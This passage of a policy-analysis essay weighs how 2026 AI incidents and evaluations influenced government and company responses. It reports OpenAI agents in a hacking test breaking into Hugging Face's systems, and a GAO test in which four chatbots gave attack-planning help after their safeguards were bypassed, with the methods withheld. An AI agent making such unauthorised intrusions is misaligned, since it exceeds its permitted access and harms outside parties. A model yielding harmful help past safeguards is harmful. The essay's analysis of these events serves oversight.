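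It is also unclear whether the order's main purpose is safety. Before Mythos, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively barred it from government work. By May, the White House was looking for ways to let agencies use the company's new models despite the label. The order Trump signed gives the government early access and the NSA a leading role, and people who wanted the model's abilities for themselves would probably have written something similar. A Tech Policy Press article objects that a model has not passed a safety review if intelligence agencies understand it but the public doesn't. The administration may have both feared Mythos and wanted to use it, and the public record doesn't show which motive was stronger.

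### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Of the year's events, this one best supports the view that incidents affect policy more than measurements do, although it began in a test.

OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training has the clearest cause, because the company itself attributed the pause to the hacking. It could have given a different reason, since at about the same time it had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Citing the new model's strength would have been more flattering than the embarrassing admission that its own agents had attacked another company, so OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible.

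Outside investigators, including METR, then examined the hacking, and METR and Redwood Research reviewed how OpenAI monitors its agents. In September, Altman promised evaluators access, which led to agreements with four organisations in November. It is hard to think of a benchmark result that has given outsiders access to a company so quickly. The incident had advantages over a score because it had a victim outside the company and nobody could dismiss the conditions as artificial. But it did not show how often such behaviour occurs. AISI's summer tests counted unauthorised actions over many runs, so they at least allow a comparison with the next model under the same conditions.

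Calls to slow down are harder to explain. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents the essay as a response to the year's hacking incidents and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But Amodei also had information the public lacked. Anthropic had invited METR to study how fast its models were improving because the company expected progress to speed up, and METR had by then been inside Anthropic for a month. Amodei may have written the essay because of the incidents, the internal figures or both. The incidents better explain why rival companies, which had not seen Anthropic's figures, agreed so readily.

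President Trump's position hardly changed after the hacking. He still objected to restricting companies while America was ahead of China, almost the same reason he had given in May for refusing to sign the order. If the hacking had changed his mind, we would expect him to have given different reasons, or at least to have supported the slowdown. He opposed it, as did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

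The timing also makes it doubtful that the incident led to the laws on AI auditors that Governor Newsom signed in September. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the general idea of regulating auditors probably predated the hacking. However, they can amend bills heavily in the summer, and alarm in July may have won a few votes.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November was about the speed of progress at Anthropic rather than the danger of a particular model. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). They saw data on training and computing power, examined the results of unreleased models and interviewed staff. They estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined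 tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimates that progress is 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, so a year's worth of earlier progress now takes between four and about nine months. The estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is narrower. It puts the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

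METR also estimated that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. Read literally, the estimate means that if the company now moves at twice its old speed, it would move at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants, and that the models did not yet make the main contributions on their own.

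Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models to which METR had been given access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone with only the public results could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The internal scores make the single-jump explanation much harder to believe.

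In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the newest model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also warned that its index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

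The redactions are a more serious problem for readers. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret some of the data.

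Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument, but it applies to exactly the details a sceptic would need. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may see faster progress as a reason to buy.

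According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Critics often suspect evaluators of confirming what they already believe, so the team's surprise makes the finding more credible than the redactions would suggest.

The people known to have changed position are specialists. Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's central estimate is far above that. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast, because he thought the companies had been saying the same thing for months. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that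 policy and what new safety measures it planned. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra and takes burdensome measures as a result, that will be a much stronger case of instrumental use than a revised forecast.

No government is known to have changed a rule because of the report by late November, but it had been out for only two or three weeks by then. The report can't have prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came almost eight weeks before the report was published.

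### A covert test for Congress

On 18 November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of covert tests it had run in the spring. Its investigators had tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. All four gave usable help within 12 hours, once the investigators had got past the chatbots' safeguards. GAO withheld the methods and did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

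This was a demonstration in which GAO tested each chatbot once. One success can show that a persistent person can get past a chatbot's safeguards, but not how often people succeed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, which makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

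GAO acknowledged that the details were not novel and that many were available online. It claimed that AI adds danger because the chatbots reduced weeks or months of work to hours. That may well be right, but no comparison group attempted the same task with a search engine. A randomised trial of the sort Wei considers most realistic would have measured the difference.

The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) adds that the chatbots planned the attack "when asked to". But the safeguards on all four had responded at first, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account, as the article explains further down.

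Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had requested the audit. She said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate homeland security committee would examine AI risks. The request and the audit, which began in December 2025, predate Mythos, so she was already concerned about the subject. The results gave her a vivid way to make the case to others. This has something in common with symbolic use, but it would be unfair to call the audit a mere pretext, because she would have found it much harder to say that Congress must act at once if all four chatbots had held out for weeks.

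The GAO test can explain the subject of the hearing, but Hassan's ability to call it depends on the November elections. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) says she is expected to lead the committee because Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. If Republicans had kept the Senate, she could have issued statements about the test but not set the committee's agenda.

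### Voters, lobbyists and employees

Public hostility to AI is the most important rival explanation for Washington's change in policy. By April, only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and many blamed it for threatening their jobs or raising their electricity bills. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told GZERO Media that opposing all regulation would soon be politically untenable. Binkley and O'Brien describe Republicans as divided between embracing the industry and siding with sceptical voters.

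If voters had been the main cause, one would expect the order Trump signed to deal with jobs or electricity, but it deals with hacking. Suppose someone initially thinks Mythos and public hostility are equally likely to have been the main cause. If she would expect an order about hacking 80% of the time under the first explanation and 20% under the second, she should now put the odds at four to one in favour of Mythos. Those percentages are her own judgements, not measurements, but stating them makes her reasoning easier to criticise. The calculation also treats the two causes as alternatives, when they may have worked together. Voters' anger had built up over a long time, so it doesn't explain well why meetings were called within days, but it may explain why Trump revived the order twelve days after dropping it.

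Lobbying explains the terms of the order better than it explains why the order was issued. The timing of the cancellation, the reports of industry pushback and the cut from 90 days to 30 all suggest that lobbying had an influence. Trump's stated reason was competition with China, which is also the industry's usual argument, so we can't separate his own view from the one that companies pressed on him. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who has advised a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that the reversals reflected competing factions inside the administration.

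METR's report came out two days after the elections of 3 November, and GAO's became public two weeks after them, so neither can have influenced the elections. The elections may have made politicians more cautious about AI beforehand, but their clearest effect came afterwards, on who controls the committees.

The letter from more than 1,100 scientists and AI company employees appeared in July, so it cannot have influenced the June order or anything before it. It could have contributed to the companies' conduct in August and September. OpenAI gave the hacking as the reason for its pause, but this is only weak evidence against the letter's influence, because a company that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers has good reason to listen to them and would probably do so in private. If the letter mattered, companies with many signatories probably slowed down more than those with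 few, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

The table treats the American and British responses to Mythos separately, because officials in the two countries relied on different evidence.

| Episode | Type of evidence | Response | Strength of the causal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in the United States | Demonstrations by the company, and its decision to withhold the model | Meeting with banks; voluntary testing order of 2 June | Strong for the timing and the focus on hacking; weak for any effect of AISI's scores |
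| Mythos Preview in Britain | AISI's standardised measure, after the company's demonstrations | Letters to businesses and operators of essential services | Strong that officials used the measure; uncertain that they would not have written without it |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Incident that began in a test | OpenAI's two-week pause; outside inquiries; calls for a slowdown | Strong for the pause; moderate for the calls; weak for new laws |
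| METR's report on Anthropic | Measure based on internal data, with much of the evidence redacted | Specialists revised their forecasts; no known change in government rules by late November | Moderate for beliefs; too early to judge for policy |
| GAO's chatbot test | Demonstration | Senate hearing planned for the new Congress | Moderate for the subject of the hearing; weak for the decision to hold one, which also needed the election result |
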